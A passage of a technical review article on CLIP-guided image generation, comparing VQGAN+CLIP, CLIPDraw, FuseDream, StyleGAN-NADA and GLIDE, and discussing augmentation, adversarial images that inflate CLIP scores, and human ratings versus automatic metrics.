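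Crowson and colleagues mention that a random crop could cut out an important object, but say this causes no problems in practice. The repeated subjects suggest that it does. Neither paper varied the crop size and counted the subjects, which would have directly tested whether cropping causes the repetition.

Crops were necessary because CLIP's input size is so small that a larger picture loses its details when shrunk to fit. When Colton and colleagues had Big Sleep score only the whole picture instead of the usual 128 crops, the method stopped working. Sloan made the same picture with 30, 20, 10 and 2 crops and found that fewer crops made it blurrier and more general, though not clearly worse.

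### What augmentation and the penalty fixed

In the supplement to *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson and colleagues report that random shifts and tilts reduced clutter and the repetition of subjects, changes of perspective made three-dimensional shapes more consistent, and added noise separated the foreground from the background. They also credit the penalty on the latent code with finer detail, and report that pictures made without it tended to look muddled.

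The only evidence for these claims is pictures, without scores, human ratings or repeated runs. For each of the three alterations, the supplement shows one prompt drawn without augmentation, with that alteration alone and with all three. For the penalty, it shows four prompts. Two runs on the same prompt can give quite different pictures, so one picture per setting isn't enough to distinguish the effect of the setting from chance. The claim that augmentation helps is credible because other groups also saw a benefit, but the claims about how much each alteration contributes are closer to impressions.

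The two papers also give different reasons why augmentation helps. For Crowson and colleagues, the gradient from a single view is noisy, and averaging over many views makes each step more reliable. Frans and colleagues used augmentation to keep a drawing recognizable under distortion, because without it the search often finds adversarial images. When they optimized brush strokes without augmentation, the drawings scored highly but were "nonsense when viewed by humans". Noise alone doesn't explain this result, since it should have made a high score hard to reach. Augmentation must therefore also change which images score highly, because a pattern that depends on exact positions and colours loses its high score once the picture is shifted or tinted. *FuseDream* later defined a score based on this kind of averaging.

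### Pixels, brush strokes and generators

CLIPDraw also helps show what the image generator contributes, because Frans and colleagues ran the same CLIP objective on different kinds of picture. Each run took 250 steps.

| What the search could change | Augmentation | What Frans and colleagues saw |
|---|---|---|
| The colour values of a 224 by 224 picture | Yes | Interesting textures, but no coherent colours and shapes |
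| 256 brush strokes | Yes | Varied drawings that people could recognize |
| 256 brush strokes | No | High scores, but nonsense to people |
| BigGAN's latent code, using Murdock's method | Yes | Detailed pictures, but failures on prompts far from BigGAN's training data |

The search produced recognizable drawings only when it used augmentation and was restricted to brush strokes rather than pixels. The researchers did not report the scores or ask people to rate the results, so this conclusion again rests on how the pictures look. However, they say that they did not select these examples to make a point, unlike some others in the paper.

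The search has far less freedom with brush strokes than with pixels. Each stroke is a curve with three to five control points, a thickness, a colour and a transparency, so 256 strokes have about 2,800 to 3,800 adjustable numbers, compared with 150,528 for the pixel image. Strokes are also poor at producing fine texture. With only 16 strokes for "The Eiffel Tower", the program drew the tower as a few straight lines. Shading and background appeared only with more strokes.

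Other attempts without a generator had similar trouble. The CLIP+FFT notebook adjusted the wave patterns that add up to a picture rather than individual pixels. AI Weirdness' *Lucid deep dreaming* found some of its pictures striking but warned that guessing the prompts might take imagination. In *Attempting to generate images using nothing but CLIP*, a later forum discussion, a programmer reported that the approach "sort of works". A reply recommended searching the latent code of a generator that easily produces realistic images, such as BigGAN or VQGAN.

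The generator supplies much of what CLIP does not enforce, such as plausible surfaces, lighting and outlines. BigGAN supplies whole objects, which limits the search more and also leaves dogs and birds in pictures of other things. VQGAN mainly supplies convincing small areas, so it can draw a much wider range of subjects, but the areas fit together less coherently. ML Berkeley noted that just replacing BigGAN with VQGAN changed the style completely, from something like paintings to something more like sculpture.

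Frans and colleagues warned that images made by this kind of search often fool the scoring system or stop looking natural. They wrote that a picture may match the CLIP objective very closely and still look messy and ugly to a person. They recommended adding constraints, such as requiring a second network to classify the picture as real.

### Human ratings

Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well each picture matched its prompt from 1 to 5, and told them to put the match above visual quality. They compared their pictures with those from minDALL-E, a much smaller, independent imitation of DALL-E, and from two versions of GLIDE. One version of GLIDE used CLIP guidance, and the other used classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the model's own predictions with and without the prompt. The table matches the paper's lettered scores to its lettered list of prompts.

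| Prompt | VQGAN+CLIP | GLIDE, CLIP guidance | minDALL-E | GLIDE, classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting of a candy dish | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Coloured pencil drawing of a waterfall | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Fantasy painting of a city by Ivan Aivazovsky | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Painting of a building in a serene landscape | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Sketch of a 3D printer by Leonardo da Vinci | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
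| Autogyro flying car, trending on artstation | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Astronaut in the style of van Gogh | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Baba Yaga's house + fantasy art | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Pickled eggs, tempera on wood | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Effervescent hope | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| The Tower of Babel by J.M.W. Turner | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Futuristic city in synthwave style | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
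| **Mean** | **4.6** | **3.3** | **2.7** | **2.3** |

VQGAN+CLIP came first on 11 of the 12 prompts. If it and CLIP-guided GLIDE were equally good on prompts like these, it would lead on at least 11 by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The researchers also gave the other methods an advantage by showing the best of five pictures from each of them but an unselected picture from their own method.

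That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because VQGAN+CLIP is much slower. It took 188 seconds to make one picture on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. In that time GLIDE could have made about 19 pictures and minDALL-E about 11.

The choice of prompts matters more. Crowson and colleagues had long experience with such models when they wrote the prompts, but they didn't know how each model would do on them. Eleven of the twelve prompts name an artist, a medium, a style or an art website. The exception, "effervescent hope", received the method's lowest rating. None specifies a photograph, a number of objects or a particular arrangement, so they barely test CLIP's known weaknesses. The method's defects are also less noticeable in art. Colton and colleagues had found that Big Sleep did best with artists such as Picasso, in whose work jumbled scenes look natural, and worse with more realistic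 painters.

Crowson and colleagues compared VQGAN+CLIP with the small GLIDE models that OpenAI released publicly, which were trained on a filtered set of pictures and had under a billion parameters. They had asked to study the full system, which had about 5 billion, but were refused. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how VQGAN+CLIP would compare with the full GLIDE. They also found that CLIP guidance did better than classifier-free guidance, while OpenAI's raters, judging OpenAI's own models, preferred classifier-free guidance.

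The paper doesn't state the number of raters, but every rating fits a multiple of one sixth, which suggests there were only six.

Even with these reservations, an average of 4.6 for unselected pictures is good evidence that people often recognized what the prompts had asked for. That average would be hard to explain if CLIP guidance usually produced adversarial images. A small check that didn't use CLIP also supports this. The team generated paintings in the name of six famous artists and ran them through Google's reverse image search, and the closest match was always a real painting by that artist. The paper doesn't report CLIP similarities for the rated pictures, so we can't tell from it whether people preferred the ones with higher similarity.

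The *VQGAN-CLIP* project page from EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, describes the results less favorably than the ratings suggest. It says they are generally worse than those of models trained to turn text into images, but take far fewer resources to produce.

### Why people wanted the pictures

Many people liked these pictures for reasons other than accuracy. ML Berkeley thought they looked as if an alien had made them, and that this was much of their charm. An animator told Artnet News that he had dropped everything when he discovered Crowson's program and had made AI art every day since. VQGAN+CLIP pictures appeared on the covers of academic journals and in galleries, and some sold for thousands of dollars.

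This popularity is weaker evidence of accuracy than the ratings, because users chose which pictures to share. Colton and colleagues warned that the hundreds of handpicked pictures on social media made the method look more successful than it was. Users also learned which words worked, and many added "unreal engine", the name of a video game engine, to make pictures look more realistic. Dwyer found that this made the pictures match the rest of the prompt less closely.

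Crowson and colleagues observed that many users stopped a run halfway, painted out stray textures and unwanted objects by hand, and restarted the run from the corrected picture.

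## FuseDream: a higher score with almost no change to the picture

A search guided by CLIP can greatly raise the CLIP score without making the picture match the prompt any better. Liu and colleagues showed this in December 2021 with two small experiments. They were developing FuseDream, a text-to-image program that searches BigGAN's latent code as Big Sleep does, and existing methods had disappointed them. For "A photo of a blue dog", Big Sleep produced nothing they could clearly recognize, and maximizing CLIP similarity with a standard optimizer did even worse.

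### A photograph that looks the same but scores higher

Liu and colleagues took an ordinary photograph $I$ and a text $T$, and looked for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that would raise the CLIP similarity while staying below a small limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; s(T, I + \delta)$$

They used the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had published in 2014 as a way to fool image classifiers. It computes the gradient of the score for every colour value in the image. It then moves every value by the same small amount, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

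$$I' = I + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_I \, s(T, I)\big)$$

The new image looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP similarity.

Some arithmetic shows how such a small change can have such a large effect. For a small step, the change in the score is roughly the sum, over all colour values, of the gradient times the change in that value. The method gives each change the same sign as its gradient, so every term in the sum is positive:

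$$\Delta s \approx \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial I_i} \right| = \epsilon \, n \, \bar{g}$$

Here $n$ is the number of colour values, 150,528 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and $\bar{g}$ is the average size of the gradient. If the values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. Suppose the average gradient is 0.0005, a figure made up for this example. The score then rises by about

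$$150{,}528 \times \frac{1}{255} \times 0.0005 \approx 0.3$$

A good match between a photograph and its caption often has a cosine of only about 0.3, so this gain would be very large, even though each colour value contributes only about 0.000002 to it. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step.

Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect, because about half of them would lower the score and cancel out the rest. If all the gradients are equally large, the typical net change is $\epsilon \bar{g} \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.0008, which is 388 times smaller than when every change raises the score. A researcher could therefore test CLIP on thousands of slightly noisy photographs and find its scores stable. The weakness appears only in a search for changes that raise the score, which is what CLIP guidance does.

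### A dog that scores as a cat

A search over BigGAN's latent code has much less freedom than this attack, since it can't set each colour value separately. Liu and colleagues tested whether this restriction was enough to prevent adversarial images. They started from a latent code that generates a dog and changed the code to raise the picture's CLIP similarity to "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed the dog, in slightly different colours.

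The second run started from the same dog but maximized AugCLIP, FuseDream's modified CLIP score. This time the dog quickly turned into a white cat. Plain CLIP similarity rose by a similar amount in both runs, so the recoloured dog scored about as high as the cat.

This failure differs from that of Big Sleep's collapsed pictures, which probably had low scores. In the dog-to-cat run, the search raised the score as intended, so anyone watching only the score would have thought the run was going well. A test of realism might also have missed the problem, because the picture still looked like a normal dog.

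Both experiments are single examples. They show that CLIP similarity can rise a lot with almost no visible change to the picture, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often a plain search ends this way.

### Averaging over altered copies

AugCLIP is the average CLIP similarity over random augmentations of the picture:

$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(T, I) = \mathbb{E}_{I' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I)} \big[ s(T, I') \big]$$

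Here $\pi(\cdot \mid I)$ is the distribution of altered copies of $I$, which Liu and colleagues made by recolouring, shifting and resizing $I$ at random and cutting out parts of it. VQGAN+CLIP had already averaged over altered crops during its search, but FuseDream also uses the average as a score for choosing among pictures.

Liu and colleagues argue that AugCLIP is harder to fool because a change must raise the score of most of the altered copies. The average score also varies more smoothly as the picture changes, which gives an attack less to exploit. They expect the alterations to do little harm to the score's meaning, since CLIP's training pictures already showed things in many colours, positions and views.

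Suppose the gradient at each pixel is unrelated from one altered copy to the next. Averaging over $K$ copies then makes the typical gradient $\sqrt{K}$ times smaller, so with 100 copies the possible gain in the earlier example falls from 0.3 to 0.03. But a change that draws a recognizable cat's ear should raise the score of nearly every copy, so averaging leaves its gradient mostly intact. In reality, the gradients of different copies are partly related, so averaging gives less protection than this calculation suggests.

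Raising AugCLIP also raised plain CLIP similarity, because the original picture is much like its altered copies. But much of the gain from raising plain CLIP similarity depended on exact pixel values, so AugCLIP did not rise by a similar amount.

Liu and colleagues report that AugCLIP also withstood the fast gradient sign method, which is a fairly weak test because it takes only one step. A harder test would be a search that takes many steps and computes its gradients through the augmentations. The pixel search in *CLIPDraw* came close to such a test, and its incoherent results suggest that averaging over augmentations helps most when a generator also restricts the search.

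The supplement to *FuseDream* compares pictures made with each type of augmentation alone and with all of them together. Liu and colleagues judged the pictures made with all of them to be the best. The scores printed with the pictures are weaker evidence, because they are AugCLIP scores computed with all the augmentations, and only the search that used all of them had maximized that score.

### Getting stuck near the starting picture

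A search can also fail because it reaches a picture that no small change improves, although a much better picture exists elsewhere. AugCLIP makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. FuseDream therefore draws 10,000 random starting points, with classes chosen at random from ImageNet's 1,000, and keeps the few with the highest AugCLIP scores. It then searches over weighted mixtures of their latent codes:

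$$\xi = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, \xi_i$$

The program adjusts both the codes $\xi_i$ and the weights $w_i$. Changing a weight can alter the whole picture at once, which makes it easier to leave a poor region.

For a simple prompt such as "A photo of a cat", selecting the starting pictures may matter more than mixing them. ImageNet includes several breeds of cat, so dozens of the 10,000 starting pictures would probably show a cat, and the search would rarely have to start from a dog. This avoids the dog-to-cat problem, but the score is still just as easy to fool.

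### The same failures in image editing

Gal, Patashnik and colleagues described adversarial results in *StyleGAN-NADA* (2021), four months before FuseDream. They worked with StyleGAN, a generator that draws one kind of thing very realistically, such as faces or dogs. They wanted to retrain it to draw something else, such as cats, using text instead of new pictures. Training it to maximize plain CLIP similarity consistently failed to produce meaningful results, whatever the subject.

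Retraining changes the generator, so nothing keeps its pictures natural. Gal and colleagues found that the generator learned to add pixel-level patterns that fooled CLIP. Its pictures also became increasingly alike, because plain similarity doesn't reward variety. If one picture scores highest for "cat", a generator that always draws that picture gets the best possible score.

Their solution was to compare changes instead of finished pictures. They kept a frozen copy of the original generator and gave both generators the same latent code $w$:

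$$\Delta T = f_{\text{text}}(\text{cat}) - f_{\text{text}}(\text{dog})$$

$$\Delta I = f_{\text{image}}\big(G_{\text{new}}(w)\big) - f_{\text{image}}\big(G_{\text{old}}(w)\big)$$

$$\text{Loss} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\| \, \|\Delta T\|}$$

The loss is low when the change from the old picture to the new one points in the same direction in CLIP's vector space as the change from "dog" to "cat". Always drawing the same picture no longer gives a low loss, because the directions from many different dogs to one picture can't all match the direction between the texts. An adversarial pattern would also have to work on every dog the generator can draw. AugCLIP makes adversarial patterns harder to find in a similar way, but there the pattern has to work on many versions of one picture.

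Gal and colleagues expected a search with a fixed generator to be safer because it tends to keep pictures realistic. FuseDream's dog picture stayed realistic, as they expected, but it still had the wrong animal.

CLIP similarity can also rise when a picture matches only part of the prompt. *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) studied StyleCLIP, which edits a picture by changing StyleGAN's latent code to raise CLIP similarity, while other terms keep the result close to the original. For "A person with purple hair", StyleCLIP changed the colour of the person's shirt and the background. Paiss and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the similarity and found that the score often depended on only some of the important words. They then added a term that rewards a contribution from every descriptive word.

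Forty-six people rated edits of pictures from 20 random starting points, scoring each edit from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt and on how well it preserved the person's identity.

| Prompt | Match, StyleCLIP | Match, with the added term | Identity, StyleCLIP | Identity, with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with a beard | 2.92 | 4.28 | 3.61 | 2.23 |
| A person with purple hair | 1.17 | 2.29 | 4.13 | 3.51 |
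| A blond man | 3.93 | 4.28 | 3.67 | 2.63 |
| A person with grey hair | 2.59 | 3.27 | 3.82 | 3.10 |

StyleCLIP preserved identity better partly because it often left the picture almost unchanged, as in the dog example. Two of the prompts describe a man, so a correct edit of a picture of a woman had to change her identity.

Paiss and colleagues tried eight strengths for the added term, including zero, and kept the result with the highest CLIP similarity. People rated only the cases in which the chosen strength was above zero. The new edits therefore scored at least as high with CLIP as the StyleCLIP edits they replaced, and people also found them a better match on average. Unlike in the dog-to-cat example, the worse picture did not have the higher CLIP score. The search without the added term had missed a better picture, either because it got stuck or because the terms that protect the original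 restricted it.

The purple shirt isn't a clear adversarial image either, since people can see the purple. It looks more like CLIP's known weakness at connecting a colour with the right object. Yu, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022), where a search for "Green Lipstick" can get stuck after turning other areas green, such as the hair. They averaged over random changes of perspective for the same reason that Liu and colleagues used augmentation. They also found that the loss from *StyleGAN-NADA* can take an edit too far, because it fixes the edit's direction but not its size.

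### Two scorers, opposite rankings

Liu and colleagues also tested FuseDream on 30,000 captions from MS-COCO. They measured R-precision, the share of pictures whose true caption ranks first among 100. They ranked the captions once with CLIP and once with the older retrieval model that Xu and colleagues had built for AttnGAN.

Several later generators also trained with that model, including DM-GAN and the one in *Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training* (2019). FuseDream and Big Sleep used only CLIP for guidance.

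| Pictures | R-precision with CLIP | R-precision with the older model | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.84% | 68.58% | 6.09 |
| AttnGAN | 65.66% | 82.98% | 28.76 |
| DM-GAN | 65.45% | 91.87% | 27.34 |
| Big Sleep | 91.89% | 28.75% | 66.46 |
| FuseDream, 5 starting points | 96.43% | 65.56% | 21.16 |
| FuseDream, 10 starting points | 98.46% | 66.06% | 21.89 |

Every generator in the table scores higher than real photographs on the scoring model that helped make its pictures, and lower than them on the other. DM-GAN scores 63 points higher than Big Sleep with the older model and 26 points lower with CLIP, so which generator appears to follow its prompts better depends on the scoring model.

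The held-out scorer also gives a better idea of how much FuseDream improved on Big Sleep. R-precision rises by at most 7 points with CLIP, partly because Big Sleep was already near the maximum score, but more than doubles with the older model, to within 3 points of real photographs. This suggests that FuseDream's pictures really did match their captions better. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AugCLIP, because FuseDream also chose its starting points differently and produced more realistic pictures. A larger version of FuseDream, which makes 512 by 512 pixel pictures, scored about 64% with the older model and over 98% with CLIP.

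### How far the comparison can be trusted

The older model fails to pick the true caption for almost a third of real photographs, although people wrote those captions while looking at the pictures. Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019) suggest one reason in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, which is also the source of the older-model figures for photographs and DM-GAN. The generators they studied tended to make the whole background match one word in the caption, such as white for "snow", blue for "surf" or green for "grass". In a real photograph, a person or an animal may cover much of the background, so an almost entirely white picture can match a caption about snow better than a photograph of a skier does.

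If this is right, a generator could beat photographs without having trained with the scorer, and *TISE* reports such a case. It lists R-precision with both scorers for five generators, including StackGAN, which is older than the retrieval model and so can't have trained with it. For 50 captions, forty people also rated how plausible the pictures were given the caption and how natural they looked. The last column gives these ratings as a percentage of the maximum.

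| Pictures | R-precision with the older model | R-precision with CLIP | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN | 72.03% | 38.46% | 28.45 |
| AttnGAN | 83.76% | 50.92% | 37.40 |
| DM-GAN | 92.23% | 65.91% | 41.47 |
| CPGAN | 93.59% | 70.36% | 43.73 |
| AttnGAN++ | 96.39% | 73.37% | 45.01 |
| Real photographs | 67.35% | 83.65% | 99.82 |

StackGAN scores about 5 points above real photographs with the older model, so scoring higher than photographs doesn't prove that a generator was trained with the scorer. The other four generators build on AttnGAN and score 16 to 29 points above photographs. Training with the scorer probably explains much of that larger gap, but some of it may come from general improvements in the generators.

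The figures for photographs and DM-GAN are close to those of Liu and colleagues, but the CLIP figure for AttnGAN is 50.92% against their 65.66%. Neither paper explains the difference. AttnGAN scores well below photographs by either figure.

Both scorers ranked the five generators in the same order as people did. The older model fails badly only on photographs, which it ranks last and people ranked far ahead of everything else. A measure that generators have trained on can therefore still be useful for comparing those generators, but misleading about pictures made in another way. Even among generators, the older model's ranking does not always match people's. It had put DM-GAN ahead of OP-GAN, but when Hinz and colleagues asked 200 people to choose the best match among pictures from five generators, their own OP-GAN was chosen most often, with 25.17% of 10,000 choices against 22.42% for DM-GAN.

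Results from a third scorer support the idea that the generators had adapted to the older model. Zhang and colleagues computed R-precision with a model trained on Conceptual Captions, which doesn't overlap with MS-COCO. OP-GAN, which had reached 89.01% with the model used in its training, fell to 49.80%, while photographs got 69.36%. Their XMC-GAN reached 71.00%, slightly above photographs, although it hadn't trained with this scorer. People also ranked its pictures as the best match in 74.1% of comparisons with three other generators. This is another reason not to treat the score of real photographs as an upper limit for generators that haven't adapted to the scorer.

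Big Sleep's low score with the older model may also be due to style. That model was trained on MS-COCO photographs, and Big Sleep's pictures look quite different from photographs, as its FID of 66.46 confirms. The model might rank captions badly for a painting that a person would recognize at once. CLIP should work better on paintings because its training pictures came from all over the internet. FuseDream's results also fit this explanation, since its pictures are closer to photographs by FID and score much higher with the older model.

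Style probably isn't the whole explanation, because Colton and colleagues had also found few of Big Sleep's pictures worth showing to others. Human ratings of how well the pictures match their captions could separate the effect of style from that of optimizing for CLIP, but Liu and colleagues report no such ratings for either program.

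## GLIDE: human raters disagree with the CLIP score

Nichol and colleagues published *GLIDE* in December 2021, the same month as *FuseDream*, and had human raters evaluate the images. They compared two ways of strengthening the prompt's influence on the same text-to-image model, CLIP guidance and a method that doesn't use CLIP. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but the raters preferred the other method's images for both realism and match to the caption.

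### How a diffusion model makes a picture

GLIDE is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a real picture in many small steps until almost nothing of the picture is left:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the real picture, $\epsilon$ is fresh, normally distributed noise and $\alpha_t$ is slightly below 1. A network learns to predict the noise in the noisy picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it uses the network's prediction to get a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$, then randomly draws a slightly cleaner picture from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

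GLIDE's main network has 3.5 billion parameters and takes both the prompt and the noisy picture as input. Nichol and colleagues trained it on the same captioned pictures as DALL-E. The network generates 64-by-64-pixel pictures, using 250 steps in the evaluations, and a second diffusion model enlarges them to 256 by 256. Because the prompt is an input, it shapes the picture even in "unguided" GLIDE, and guidance strengthens its influence.

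### Two kinds of guidance

CLIP guidance shifts the mean of each denoising step in the direction that raises CLIP similarity:

$$\hat{\mu} = \mu + s\, \Sigma\, \nabla_{x_t}\big(f_{\text{image}}(x_t) \cdot f_{\text{text}}(T)\big)$$

If both vectors have length 1, the product in brackets is the CLIP similarity. The guidance scale $s$ sets how strongly the CLIP gradient changes the image, and at $s = 0$ CLIP has no influence. Big Sleep used the gradient to change a latent code, so it could only produce images that BigGAN could generate. In GLIDE the gradient changes the colour values directly, but the diffusion model takes another denoising step after each change, which tends to make the picture look more real.

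Classifier-free guidance runs the diffusion model twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty text ($\emptyset$), and exaggerates the difference between the two noise predictions:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t \mid \emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t \mid T) - \epsilon(x_t \mid \emptyset)\big)$$

At $s = 1$ this is the model's prediction with the prompt. Suppose that, for one colour value, the model predicts noise of 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. At $s = 3$ the program uses 0.22, which triples the difference made by the prompt. This method also needs predictions without a prompt, so Nichol and colleagues trained the model further with 20% of the captions replaced by empty text.

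The formula has a justification in Bayes' rule. The probability that a picture belongs to a prompt is proportional to how likely the picture is given the prompt, divided by how likely it is in general. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(T \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid T) - \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

A diffusion model's noise predictions estimate the two terms on the right, apart from a common factor. Exaggerating the difference between the predictions therefore resembles following the gradient of a classifier that comes from the diffusion model itself rather than from a separate scorer.

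Ho and Salimans developed classifier-free guidance partly because they suspected that the existing method, classifier guidance, produced adversarial images (*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, 2022; first presented at a workshop in 2021). Classifier guidance pushes each denoising step along the gradient of an image classifier. It improved FID and Inception Score, but both measures also rely on an image classifier, so Ho and Salimans asked whether the improvement came simply from attacking classifiers. The same question applies to CLIP guidance, which uses CLIP in place of the classifier.

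Ho and Salimans's results show that a classifier-based score can rise without an attack on a classifier. On 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet pictures, strong classifier-free guidance raised Inception Score from 53.7 to 260.2 without using a classifier's gradient. FID improved slightly with very weak guidance, from 1.80 to 1.55, then worsened to 26.22 at the strongest setting as the pictures became less varied. Ho and Salimans also note that the difference between two network outputs is generally not the gradient of any classifier, so a step in that direction is generally not a gradient attack on one.

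### Noisy pictures and ordinary CLIP

CLIP was trained on finished pictures from the internet. The intermediate images in a diffusion run are noisy, and the early ones show nothing a person could recognize. CLIP still returns a similarity and a gradient for them, but its training does not ensure that either is meaningful.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, demonstrated the effect with image classifiers. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards a class such as "goldfinch". The result looked like the bird when the classifier had been trained on noisy pictures, but was unrecognizable with an ordinary classifier. Averaging the ordinary classifier's gradient over ten altered copies of the image restored some of the bird's colour and shape. When they used an ordinary classifier to guide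 a diffusion model, the classifier's loss could be low even when the guidance had failed, much like the recoloured dog that scored as a cat.

Their explanation is that noise smooths the scorer. If a loss is never larger than $C$ and one averages it over noise of size $\sigma$, then changing the picture by one unit can change the average by at most

$$C \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \sigma^2}}$$

A classifier trained on noisy images learns something close to this average, so tiny changes to an image can't move its output much. The limit on that movement depends heavily on the noise level, rising from $1.6\,C$ when $\sigma$ is 0.5 to about $80\,C$ when $\sigma$ is 0.01. The protection is therefore strong early in a run, when the layout takes shape, and almost gone in the last steps, when the diffusion model settles the fine texture. Training on noise makes adversarial images harder to find, but this argument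 gives no reason to expect that it prevents them.

Katherine Crowson's notebooks from 2021 guided diffusion models with the public version of CLIP anyway. EleutherAI's *CLIP-Guided Diffusion* describes the method as a cheap way to make pictures from text with existing models. The notebooks and the programs built on them dealt with the noise in several ways:

- **Cleaner input.** The diffusion model's noise prediction also gives a blurry estimate of the finished picture. In the version that Weights & Biases' *CLIP Guided Diffusion* documents, CLIP scored a blend of this estimate and the noisy picture, with more of the noisy picture as the run went on and the noise faded. Crowson later trained a small extra model to clean up intermediate pictures for CLIP, according to the documentation of MMagic, a software library that includes it.
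- **Augmentation.** CLIP scored many random crops at each step, as in VQGAN+CLIP. *CLIP Guided Diffusion, version 2*, a later rewrite that Crowson published under the name crowsonkb, uses 32 by default. It also takes smaller steps whenever the guidance would change the picture too much at once.
- **Extra losses.** Replicate's *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, a hosted program based on Crowson's notebook, has separate settings for the strength of CLIP, for smoothness and for keeping colours within range. It warns that the results can be unstable and that some captions need their own settings.

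Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried (2022) also used the public CLIP model to guide a diffusion model, in their case to edit part of a picture. They report in *Blended Diffusion for Text Driven Editing of Natural Images* that augmentation at each step reduced adversarial results.

OpenAI trained a new CLIP instead. Its image encoder receives a noisy picture and the current step number, but the model is otherwise trained like the original to match pictures with captions. It is a ViT-L, which is larger than the ViT-B/32 used for CLIPScore, but it takes pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. Half of its training data came from the original CLIP's dataset and half from DALL-E's. Nichol and colleagues then trained it a little further on an even broader set of internet pictures.

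GLIDE compares its approach with Crowson's notebook by using a smaller noise-aware CLIP, trained on noised images, to guide a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. This method needed no augmentation or extra losses, and the paper judges its pictures to be as good as the notebook's or better. The comparison is weak evidence about noise training by itself, because the notebook guided a 256 by 256 pixel model directly, while the noise-aware CLIP guided a 64 by 64 pixel model and left the finer detail to an upsampler. The paper also shows only sample pictures for this comparison, without ratings.

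In the same month, Liu, Park and colleagues (2021) independently made a noise-aware CLIP in *More Control for Free! Image Synthesis with Semantic Diffusion Guidance*. They needed no captions because they trained it to give a noisy picture nearly the same vector as the original CLIP gives the clean version.

### The CLIP score favours CLIP guidance

Nichol and colleagues generated images for MS-COCO captions at a range of guidance scales and plotted pairs of measures against each other. Stronger guidance usually improves one measure in a pair and worsens the other, so the useful comparison is which method worsens one measure less for the same improvement in the other. They used 30,000 samples at 64 by 64 pixels.

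Classifier-free guidance was nearly optimal on two of the plots, meaning that CLIP guidance could hardly ever beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other. The first plot compared FID with Inception Score. The second compared precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, with recall, the share of real pictures that resemble generated ones.

Contrary to the human ratings, CLIP guidance reached a much higher CLIP score than classifier-free guidance at the same FID. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was "finding adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model" rather than producing images that matched their captions better.

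The paper gives these results as curves, but Liu, Park and colleagues give numbers for a similar trade-off. They guided a diffusion model of faces with 400 prompts such as "A photo of a smiling man with glasses" and made 25 pictures for each. The original CLIP ranked each generated picture against 99 real photographs by how well they matched the prompt. LPIPS measures how much the pictures for one prompt differ visually. The last row shows results for a program that searches StyleGAN's latent code for the highest CLIP similarity.

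| Method | Generated picture ranked first | FID | LPIPS (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, guidance scale 120 | 24.8% | 19.60 | 0.650 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 160 | 26.3% | 22.63 | 0.644 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 320 | 55.3% | 28.38 | 0.610 |
| StyleGAN latent search | 74.9% | 57.45 | 0.578 |

Liu, Park and colleagues attribute the high figure in the last row to the program having optimized against the same CLIP that scored its pictures. Their own method was also connected to that CLIP, since a retrained copy of it guided the generation. A very high figure would be suspicious in any case. For example, if two of the 99 photographs also show a smiling man with glasses, an equally good generated picture should come first only about a third of the time.

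### What the raters preferred

To test their suspicion, Nichol and colleagues showed people two 256×256-pixel images and asked either which one matched the caption better or which looked more photorealistic. As in the comparison with DALL-E, a tie counted as half a win for each method.

The researchers first ran separate rounds to find the guidance scale that raters preferred for each method, with 500 comparisons on caption match and 1,000 on photorealism. Raters preferred 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. These scales aren't comparable because they multiply different quantities. The researchers then compared the two methods at these scales with each other and with unguided GLIDE, collecting 1,000 comparisons for each question, and converted the results into Elo ratings.

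| Method | Elo, caption match | Elo, photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

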